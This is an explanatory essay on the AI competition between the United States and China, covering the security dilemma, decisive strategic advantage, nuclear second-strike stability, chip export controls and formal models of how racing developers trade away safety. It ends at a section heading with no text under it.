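# The AI arms race between great powers: decisive lead or strategic instability

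## What do "arms race", "decisive lead" and "strategic stability" mean?

The AI arms race is a competition among states, and among the companies based in them, to build more capable artificial intelligence than their rivals, partly because they expect it to bring military power. The United States and China are the main parties, though analysts dispute to what extent the two governments are racing. Private companies do most of the building: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and others in China. Russia is well behind in AI but still matters because it has a very large nuclear arsenal, and its leaders have to judge what another country's AI might one day do to that arsenal.

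People who study this competition worry about two outcomes. In one, a single state gets so far ahead that it can disarm or dominate all the others. In the other, no state wins outright, but AI-enabled weapons, or the expectation of them, upset the balance that has kept nuclear powers from fighting each other, and a crisis ends in war. Fear of the first outcome, even if mistaken, can cause the second, because a government that expects its rival to become unbeatable has a reason to attack before that happens. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that even unjustified worries about a surprise attack could make leaders quicker to shoot in a crisis.

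### Arms races and the security dilemma

In an arms race, each side builds up military or militarily useful capability in response to the other's buildup, and each response prompts another. Two states that modernise their armies for unrelated reasons are not in an arms race.

Aggressive states have an obvious reason to join arms races, but states that only want to be left alone join them too. The standard explanation is the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) set out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, so those states respond in kind. States seldom have a purely defensive measure like window bars, which protect a house without threatening the neighbours. Britain, for example, once needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that could do that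 could also raid foreign coasts and cut off foreign trade, whatever the British intended.

Suppose State A fears an invasion and buys ten thousand AI-guided drones to sink landing craft. The drones are autonomous weapons, meaning that once someone activates them, they select and attack targets without further human action. Generals in neighbouring State B notice that the same drones could wreck B's airfields on the first morning of a war, so they buy drones as well. A's leaders know that their own purchase was defensive and assume B knows it too, so they conclude that B has hostile aims and order more drones. Jervis attributes this last step to a failure of empathy, in which leaders who think their peaceful aims are obvious treat any objection to their weapons as proof of hostile intent.

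In Jervis's account, the severity of the dilemma depends on two things. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage. To take invented figures, suppose A spends an extra $100 million on forces that could attack, and B can restore its safety with $50 million of defences. A then needs only $25 million to answer B, B needs $12.5 million to answer that, and the spending tapers off at a total of about $200 million. Now suppose attack is cheaper than defence, and each side needs $120 million to offset every $100 million the other spends. The responses then grow from $120 million to $144 million, $173 million and so on, stopping only when one side runs out of money.

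It also matters whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If they can, a state can buy protection without frightening anyone. In the example, B cannot tell which kind the drones are, because it cannot see from across the border what their software will do. This problem may be severe for AI in general. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the civilian and military uses of AI are deeply mixed together and often work in exactly the same way.

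Jervis thought the strongest driver of the dilemma was how much a state would suffer if it held back while the other side did not. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see. When American officials argued over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, its opponents thought the United States was far enough ahead to be safe even if the Soviet Union got the weapon first, while its supporters thought that in that case "catastrophe becomes all but certain". The two camps disagreed mostly about how much harm coming second would do, and people who argue about AI today disagree about much the same thing. A developer that believes coming second is fatal has a motive to put in more effort and also to cut its safety margin, which is the time, testing and restraint between developing a system and using it.

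### AGI, superintelligence and the decisive lead

The largest hopes and fears concern AI that could do nearly every job, rather than a single one such as guiding a drone. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI able to do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. An intelligence explosion is one route from AGI to superintelligence, in which AI does the research that improves AI, and each improved version does that research better, so progress accelerates. All of this would need a great deal of compute, the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI.

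These terms are loosely defined. Kreps and colleagues let each contributor to their collection define AGI separately, and the differences affect the argument. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, includes the capacity for autonomous self-improvement in his definition, so AGI in his sense already has the main ingredient of an intelligence explosion. James Fearon calls the phrase "vastly exceeds human capabilities" more of a placeholder than a definition, and doubts that anyone can usefully define something nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat may be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Both points seem right, and together they make it very hard to test in advance any claim about what superintelligence could do to, say, a submarine fleet.

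A decisive lead is an advantage large enough for its holder to disarm or dominate every rival. The usual term is "decisive strategic advantage", from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that this requires more than the ability to destroy, since a dominant power may also need to be safe from every present and future attack. Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on what others have, so a technology that would have let its holder conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve very little now.

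The usual test case for a decisive lead is the United States in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. Readers argued over it in the comments on *Superintelligence 7*, a 2014 post by KatjaGrace for an online reading group on Bostrom's book. One thought that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in the first year and building more bombs while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another answered that the Soviet Union had just survived losing a huge part of its territory, army and industry to Germany, so losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. Neither claim can be tested, but the exchange shows that a lead, even a monopoly on the best weapon, is decisive only if its owner has enough of the weapons, can deliver them, and can defeat the other side before it recovers.

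Writers on security often use a weaker sense, the ability to defeat or disarm a nuclear-armed rival. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls this a "decisive military advantage" and gives two conditions that superintelligence would have to meet to provide it. First, it would have to increase military capability very quickly or suddenly, because other states could keep up with gradual gains or step in and stop the project halfway. Second, it would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. A state that met this weaker standard against one rival could still be nowhere near ruling the world, since it might disarm China, for instance, and still face Russia's missiles.

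### Secure second strikes and strategic stability

The second of those conditions rests on an idea that took strategists years to work out. Nuclear deterrence is a threat to destroy an attacker's cities in retaliation, and the threat is unlikely to deter if the attack can wipe out the retaliatory weapons. Thomas Schelling, the economist who did much to create the theory, recalls in his foreword to Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013) that an American government committee finally spelled this out in 1957, twelve years into the nuclear age, and found that the United States could not count on its own retaliatory force surviving.

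It lacked a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing any first attack. A disarming strike is an attack that aims to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. Strategists also call this counterforce, and they call a perfectly successful one a "splendid first strike".

Warhead counts are a poor guide to either. According to Michael Gerson's chapter in the same book, the United States had 428 atomic weapons and the Soviet Union had 25 in 1951, and by 1953 they had 1,169 and 120. American officials were still very worried about a surprise attack. NSC-68, an influential policy paper of the period, warned that two large atomic forces facing each other might act "as an incitement to war", because whoever struck first could gain so much.

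The remedy was to make the weapons hard to destroy. The United States kept some of its bombers in the air at all times, put quick-launching missiles in scattered, hardened silos, and sent others to sea in submarines that, according to Schelling, people then believed were undetectable. A secure second strike also needs nuclear command and control that works after an attack: the sensors, communications and procedures through which leaders receive warning and order or withhold nuclear use. Missile defences make a first strike more tempting, because a shield that could never stop a full attack might still stop retaliation by a country that had already lost most of its missiles. By 1969, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Contemplating Strategic Stability*, the accepted "gold standard" was for both superpowers to have a secure second strike and be able to keep it. Whether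 AI could find the submarines or otherwise cancel this protection is contested.

A government can be safer when its enemy's weapons are protected from attack, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the government would suffer damage of 100 if the enemy struck first, and 90 if it struck first itself, because the enemy would still have weapons left. Let *p* be the probability that the enemy is about to attack. The expected damage from waiting is 100 × *p*, so attacking makes sense only if *p* is above 0.9. If the enemy's forces were so exposed that a first strike would cut the damage to 20, attacking would make sense at any *p* above 0.2. Worse, the enemy's leaders can do the same calculation, and each side knows that the other can, which raises *p* for both of them. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. He claimed only that it could turn a very bad crisis into a nuclear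 war, not that it is the main reason why such wars would start.

Strategic stability means that no nuclear power has a reason to strike first in a crisis (crisis stability) or to build up its forces quickly in peacetime (arms race stability). The two are connected because a state that doubts its weapons would survive an attack will want more of them, or different ones. The American and Soviet governments adopted much of this thinking in their 1990 *Soviet-United States Joint Statement on Future Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Arms*, in which they promised to remove incentives for a nuclear first strike and to favour weapons that could survive one.

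People disagree about the phrase more than that document suggests. James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar writing in Colby and Gerson, reports that some people use "strategic stability" to mean the absence of any armed conflict between nuclear powers, and others use it to mean peaceful relations in general. Russian officials have extended it to the balance of conventional forces. Much of the Chinese literature treats balance and symmetry as part of the concept, so some Chinese writers have doubted that it applies to China's unequal relationship with the United States. Acton prefers the narrow two-part meaning because it is clear. That meaning is also useful for discussing AI because it directs attention to particular incentives that a new technology might change.

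### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

Writers on AI often confuse two reasons for attacking first. A state attacks pre-emptively when its leaders believe that a rival is about to strike, and preventively when they expect the rival to grow stronger and would rather fight now. Bismarck, as Jervis recounts, described preventive war as "committing suicide from fear of death", although he also said that no government which thought war inevitable would be so foolish as to let the enemy choose the moment. Katzke and Futerman call an attack on a rival's unfinished superintelligence project "preemptive", but in the usual terminology it is preventive, because the project is not yet a weapon and the rival is not about to use it.

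The distinction matters because survivable forces reduce the fear that drives pre-emption, since a state that can retaliate after an attack does not have to strike first. They do much less to reassure a government that expects its rival's future AI to defeat them. Acton's definition of crisis stability, which concerns the fear that the other side is about to use nuclear weapons, does not cover this case. Yet Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, considers preventive attack the path to war most relevant to a race for AGI. Such an attack might not be nuclear, or even openly military. He lists data centres, chip factories, power supplies and researchers among the possible targets, and cyberattack, sabotage and assassination among the means. He also holds that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more to this risk than how fast the technology is advancing. On that view, a government could attack over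 a breakthrough that its rival was not close to making.

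## Are the United States and China racing, and how large is the gap?

American officials say the United States is in a race with China. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Trump administration called its 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. In September 2026, as Rendall and colleagues report, Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said the United States was ahead of China and would stay ahead. The USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) describes the two countries as "locked in a contest" that will shape the balance of power for decades.

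Declarations like these are good evidence that American leaders see a race, or find it useful to describe one, but poor evidence about Chinese intentions. They also leave unclear what winning would mean, since a plan to sell more American software abroad and a plan to build superintelligence before China could both be called plans to win at AI.

### China's aims and the two militaries

Chinese leaders also want to lead in AI, but they have described the goal differently. The State Council's 2017 AI plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, a target China could reach without building superintelligence.

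China's military ambitions are clearer. Chinese strategists write about "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI does much of the work of finding targets, planning operations and controlling weapons. The government said in its 2019 defence white paper that this kind of warfare was approaching, and Xi Jinping told the Communist Party congress in 2022 that China should develop unmanned and intelligent combat capabilities faster.

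The United States has similar programmes. In 2023 the Defense Department started Replicator to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Officials said it was meant to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The Pentagon is now setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (DefenseScoop, December 2026) reports that officials want the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Replicator fits the definition of an arms race, at least on the American side, but it was a response to the size of China's forces and would have made sense even if China had no AI.

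Military AI budgets are hard to compare because China publishes no equivalent to the Pentagon's figures. For fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, out of a total of nearly $1 trillion. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, used procurement records to estimate that the Chinese armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems. That estimate is old and based on public contracts, so the two figures are weak evidence of which country spends more today.

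Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who studies autonomous weapons, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that competition in AI does not fit the usual scholarly definition of an arms race, in which rivals' military spending grows abnormally fast because each is reacting to the other. Military AI was then a very small part of defence budgets, and AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a battleship. Autonomy was still only about 1.4% of the Pentagon's 2026 budget request. But the definition depends on how fast spending grows, and a military that gives autonomy its own command probably expects to spend much more on it. Scharre's conclusion was reasonable in 2021 but may not hold for long.

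### One race or several?

The dispute is sharper over superintelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher at Cambridge, argues that the story of China racing to superintelligence to dominate the world "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, largely agree. They see much less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race, and note that Chinese leaders do not talk in public as if they were trying to reach superintelligence first. Much of the lobbying for a race comes from technology companies, and in past arms races, groups with inside knowledge and something to gain have exaggerated foreign threats. Rendall and colleagues also point out that Washington has let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, ship its H200 chip to China under certain conditions, which would be odd if the US government were determined to win a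 race.

The chip argument has weakened since Rendall and colleagues made it in October 2026, because the United States tightened its controls the next month. Public silence is also weak evidence, since a government racing in secret would be silent too. Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is about what China is doing now. He grants that AI may at some point let a leader make its advantage last, so he is not arguing that a race would be harmless or pointless if one began.

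Some Chinese companies talk about superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) lists Alibaba among the established technology firms that explicitly aim for it. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had already called AGI the company's primary objective, and in September 2025 he set out a path through AGI to superintelligence. This is evidence against the idea that only Americans think in these terms. It is weaker evidence of the Chinese state's views, since executives in both countries have reasons to make spectacular promises to investors.

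Kyle Chan, in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, thinks Chinese developers mostly compete on efficiency (getting good results from less computing), on adoption (getting businesses and the public to use AI) and on putting AI into physical things such as robots and factory equipment. The spending figures fit this view. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI in three years, Brookings reports, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. DeepSeek and Alibaba also talk about AGI, but Chinese policymakers and the industry as a whole give the other goals more attention. Fortune (2026) describes the two countries as running parallel races under different costs and constraints. Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre, two American security analysts, also describe several races rather than one.

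It is not clear that China is winning the other races. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* finds that surveys of AI adoption give conflicting results depending on what they count. In a July 2024 survey, 83% of Chinese organisations and 65% of American ones said they used generative AI, but CSIS doubts that China has an overall advantage in adoption.

China's lead in efficiency looks shaky as well. In December 2026 the Chinese technology site Huxiu compared prices in *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article about whether the gap with the United States had widened again. The figures came from Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's main index at an average cost of $1.01 per task, while GLM-5.4, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, scored 42 at $5.08 per task. Chan's article came out in March, when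 low prices were still one of the main attractions of Chinese models.

It is also hard to infer China's aims from its developers' behaviour, because a developer that cannot get enough chips for a race to superintelligence will look much like one that does not want to join it. Chan attributes the focus on efficiency partly to government policy and partly to the industry's limits, above all a shortage of advanced chips. If the shortage is the main reason, China could change course as soon as it had the chips, but if policy is, more chips would mainly mean more AI in factories. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership can be sure which reason matters more.

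A focus on factories would still matter for security policy, since a country that gets very good at using AI in manufacturing could also build a great many drones. USCC argues that China's manufacturing strength and its open models, which anyone can download and adapt, reinforce each other because free models make it cheap to put AI into factories, logistics networks and robots.

Talk of a race can also help create one. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, compared how American officials, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries discussed DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that startled American investors in January 2025. Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, repeated the phrase "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite of 1957, while the state news agency Xinhua celebrated R1 as a triumph that had put China ahead. Liu and Widder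 describe a loop in which officials use claims about a race to justify spending and restrictions, which people then cite as proof of the race. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that China may feel forced to race if Americans insist that it already is.

On the evidence so far, the American government is trying to stay ahead of China, both militaries want AI-enabled weapons, and at least one large Chinese company says superintelligence is a goal. There is much less evidence that the Chinese state has a programme to build superintelligence first. This matters because a government that assumes its rival is already committed to racing will see little to lose by speeding up.

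### How far behind is China?

The best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones, but the size of the gap depends on the month and the test. The easiest measure to interpret is how long Chinese models take to match the level of American ones. Epoch AI, a research group, calculated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023. In September 2026, a report from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, put the delay for China's downloadable models at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a gap of up to nine months.

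Individual models can do better than the average. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached the level of one closed American model within 93 days, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The American model was not necessarily the country's best at the time, so the 93 days do not measure the gap to the frontier.

Differences in score are more confusing. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the gap was 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%, the lowest on record. On 8 December, Huxiu reported that all Chinese models had dropped out of Artificial Analysis's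 top ten. The best of them, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, 18 points (about 28%) below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The gap had been 4 points in January.

The measured gap widened over those two months partly because American models improved faster and partly because of the test itself. In a little over a month, the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1, as American companies released one model after another. The current version of the index gives 60% of its weight to questions that Artificial Analysis has not published, so developers cannot train their models on them, and 55% to long, complicated tasks that a model has to carry out by itself. Chinese models do less well on these. Four days before Huxiu's article, EconoTimes had put Kimi K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, which suggests that the figure still depends heavily on which version of the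 index, or which model, is used.

An easy test can understate the gap between two models, because both may get nearly everything right even if one is much more capable. Harder tests show the difference more clearly. They probably also matter more for military purposes, because a government is unlikely to fear a rival's AI for its skill at routine questions.

American and British government testers have measured the gap in hacking, an ability with obvious military uses, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, July 2026). One of their tests, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a complete working attack. The Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). This gap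 was far wider than the one in that summer's general rankings, but it did not last long. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that Kimi K3's successor scored 81% on a hacking test on which Kimi K3 had scored 33%. Moonshot had by then removed material about cyberattacks from its training. A military planner who relied on the July figure in November would have badly underestimated what a Chinese model could do.

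The American lead in compute is much larger than the lead in models. Huxiu cites an estimate that leading American computing power is equivalent to 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, more than 36 times what DeepSeek has. Among the computing clusters Epoch AI could identify in an earlier count, from 2025, about three-quarters of capacity was in the United States and 15% was in China. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first compares companies and the second compares countries, but both show an American lead.

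Chinese models are only months behind American ones, even though American developers have far more compute. Imitation is part of the reason. It usually costs less to reach a level that someone else has already reached, and Chinese developers have been able to train their models on the answers of American ones, a technique called distillation. Ahmed lists an American crackdown on distillation among the pressures now on Chinese developers. Companies also need compute to run experiments and serve customers, and an army would need it to run AI on a large scale in wartime. A country with a nearly equal model and a small fraction of the chips could therefore still be well behind in what it can do. Whether a lead of a few months could grow into a decisive one depends largely on how much AI speeds up its own development.

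### How export controls are meant to preserve the lead

The American government has tried to widen the gap in compute by restricting what China can buy. Nvidia and other American companies design the most advanced AI chips, and factories in Taiwan make a large share of them. American law also covers many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has used this leverage to limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The reasoning is that with fewer chips, Chinese developers can train fewer large models, run fewer experiments and serve fewer users, including military ones.

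US policy on chip exports has changed direction several times. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 it went further and set conditions for licensing the sale of H200-class chips to China. The H200 is older than Nvidia's best chip but still powerful.

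One of those conditions, published in the Federal Register, limits shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the number that the maker ships to customers in the United States, or at most a third of the combined total. Sellers also have to show that the exports will not use up factory capacity needed for American orders, and Chinese buyers have to screen out unauthorised remote users. The conditions let Nvidia earn money in China while keeping China's supply of each chip well below America's, but the limit rises whenever American demand does.

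Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could get around the controls by renting the chips in a data centre abroad, for example in Singapore or Malaysia, and using them over the internet. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, describes Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of selling this kind of access to Chinese companies.

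A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires a licence to sell or transfer advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve them have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies operating there. The Commerce Secretary judged that these five countries carry a "higher-than-normal risk" of passing chips on, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves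 to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

"Significant" means more than 12 million total processing performance (TPP) in one data centre or a group of linked ones. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800, and the limit is equivalent to about 760 H200s. That is enough for ordinary business use but far too few to train a leading model quickly. A developer might try to rent just under the limit from many separate companies, but training one model across unconnected sites is slow and awkward.

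The rule's stated purpose is to make it harder for companies in the restricted countries to train advanced models. In its announcement, BIS (2026) calls the technology "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI in general. The term does not mean that the government thinks superintelligence in the usual sense already exists. BIS also announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that he had never seen that before. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as a way to "protect America's lead in the AI race". The rule came out in the same week that Trump and Xi were due to continue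 their talks on AI in Shenzhen.

### Do the controls slow China or spur it?

DeepSeek trained R1 on Nvidia's H800, a chip that Nvidia had made less powerful so it could legally sell it in China under US export controls. As Liu and Widder recount, American officials took R1's success as a sign that the controls leaked and needed tightening. Xinhua's website took it as a sign that the controls had failed. It argued that sanctions only push Chinese firms to innovate for themselves, and described the restrictions as an attempt to strangle Chinese industry. This is close to what Jervis's account of the security dilemma would predict, since Beijing experiences controls that Washington calls protective as an attack on its economy.

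DeepSeek's success shows that a good team can do a lot with weaker chips, but not what the same team would have done with better ones, so it does not settle the question. Engineers on the Chinese site Zhihu, many of whom cheered for DeepSeek, pointed out that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips.

More recent evidence suggests that the controls are slowing China down, at least for now. Ahmed lists them among the causes of the widening gap, and Huxiu, which has no obvious reason to favour American policy, also blames a shortage of computing power and the restrictions on distillation. However, the effect of the controls is hard to separate from other causes. American companies spent enormous sums in 2026 and released new models very quickly, and they would probably have pulled ahead somewhat even if Nvidia had been free to sell to China without restriction.

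The argument that export controls spur China's chip industry depends more on their long-run effects. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) argues that Chinese policymakers now have strong reasons to build a self-sufficient chip industry. If Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best chips, they would have less reason to buy inferior Chinese ones, and Chinese chipmakers would have fewer customers to learn from. Controls could therefore delay China by several months now and still leave it with a stronger chip industry in ten years.

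The value of that trade depends on when the most powerful AI arrives. If AGI is two or three years away and brings a large military advantage, a delay of several months might matter enormously, and a Chinese chip industry that matures in the late 2030s would come too late to change the outcome. If progress is slower, the United States may have given up its hold over China's chip supply for a temporary lead.

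## Why would a competitor that fears disaster still cut safety?

A leader in AI could use a few months of its lead to test systems before using them, but it is less likely to do so if its rivals are close behind and it would strongly mind losing to them. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) provides the standard formal model of this problem. Every team in the model knows how likely its choices are to cause a disaster and wants to avoid one, yet the teams still end up taking large risks.

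### How much safety can a leader afford?

In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which represents its talent, money and equipment, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, which is equally bad for everyone. The other teams' safety levels don't affect the risk.

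Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. A government that bears its rival no ill will still has high enmity in this sense if it expects to be at the rival's mercy after losing.

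Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap *d*. If the leader picks safety *s*, the other team can overtake only by setting its own safety just below *s* − *d*. Overtaking is therefore worth about *s* − *d* to it, since that is the chance that its AI works. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. The second team will leave the leader alone only if

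*s* − *d* ≤ (1 − *e*) × *s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

So the most safety the leader can choose without letting the other team overtake it is *d*/*e*, or full safety if *d*/*e* is 1 or more. Choosing less than that adds risk without any benefit.

With a gap of 0.3, the leader is ahead by three-tenths of what a team gives up for full safety. If *e* is 0.5, the leader can set its safety as high as 0.6 without being overtaken, which leaves a 40% risk of disaster. The other team would have to cut its safety to just under 0.3 to overtake, and it already gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 by losing, so it has nothing to gain. If the leader chose 0.8 instead, the other team would overtake with safety of almost 0.5, because losing would be worth only 0.4. If *e* is 1, the leader can go no higher than 0.3, and the risk is 70%.

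With *e* at 0.5, both teams would be better off if they both chose full safety. The leader's expected payoff would rise from 0.6 to 1, and the second team's from 0.3 to 0.5. But the second team could then cut its safety to just under 0.7, win, and raise its expected payoff to almost 0.7. The leader has to expect this unless something binds the second team to full safety.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) reach the same formula as a special case of a more general model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They also give the trailing team's safety level, (1 − *e*) × *d*/*e*, which is 0.3 in the first example and 0 in the second.

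These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured *d* or *e* for real developers, and Armstrong and colleagues assume that a complete lack of precautions makes disaster certain. If it meant only a 5% chance of disaster, with *e* still at 0.5, the second team would overtake whenever it could, because winning would be worth far more to it than a percentage point or two of risk. The leader could stay ahead only by cutting its safety to 0.3, where the other team could not pass it even with no precautions. The risk would then be 3.5%, instead of the 2% that safety of 0.6 would give. Fear of disaster therefore does restrain the competitors, and those who fear it less cut safety more. Rendall and colleagues worry that this restraint could be weak in practice, and that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than lag behind a rival.

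The formula gives some support to people who want the United States to keep a large lead over China, since a larger gap lets the leader take more precautions. But a team in the model gains nothing by winning early, so it uses its whole lead for safety, while a real leader might use it to get further ahead. A large gap can also make the trailing side more desperate. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Stafford and colleagues in which a larger gap raises the risk of disaster when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low.

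The other way to increase safety is to reduce enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models a race in which every developer promises to give away part of the prize if it wins. If the winner gave half to causes that all the developers valued as much as their own success, an enmity of 1 would act like an enmity of 0.5. In the example, the leader's safety would double from 0.3 to 0.6. This might work for profits, but it is harder to see how a state could share a military advantage, because much of its value depends on the other side not having it.

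### Can it be dangerous to know where rivals stand?

It seems natural that teams would take fewer risks if they knew more about each other. Armstrong and colleagues found that they often take more. They assumed that each team's capability falls at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that differences in capability are large compared with the cost of safety, so a team gains less by cutting corners. Their formulas give these average risks of disaster:

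| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | Five teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% |

In every column, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own strength nor their rivals'. A team that doesn't know its own strength has an even chance against a single rival, and a small cut in safety barely improves that chance. Once teams know their own strength, the weak ones cut safety more, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When every team's strength is public, the leader cuts safety whenever the runner-up is close, even if both are very strong. Compared with teams knowing only their own strength, publishing everyone's therefore raises the risk from 33% to 42% in the first column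 but lowers it from 78% to 67% in the last.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, because they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Researchers are much less ignorant now that public tests rank every major model, although developers can still hide unreleased work.

The result on information also depends on how much luck affects research. In the original model, the team with the highest result always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead gave the weaker side some chance, which shrinks as the race becomes more "decisive". A state that is ahead by 0.3 after subtracting safety wins about 57% of the time when decisiveness is 1, and about 95% when it is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly improves the chance of winning. In the case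 they plotted, with high enmity, making capabilities public was safer than keeping them private when decisiveness was below about 6, and more dangerous above that.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted of factories turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States raced to close a gap that did not exist. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The case is good evidence that false beliefs can speed up a race, but weaker evidence that they lead competitors to cut safety, because a country can build more missiles without building them carelessly.

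Another reason to doubt that ignorance is best is that teams in these models choose their safety level only once, so they cannot watch a rival slow down and then do the same. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when companies race or pause, and finds that hidden capabilities make joint restraint harder to sustain when rivals can respond to each other over time. The original warning about information applies best to a close, decisive and hostile race in which nobody expects an agreement.

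### Do more competitors make it worse?

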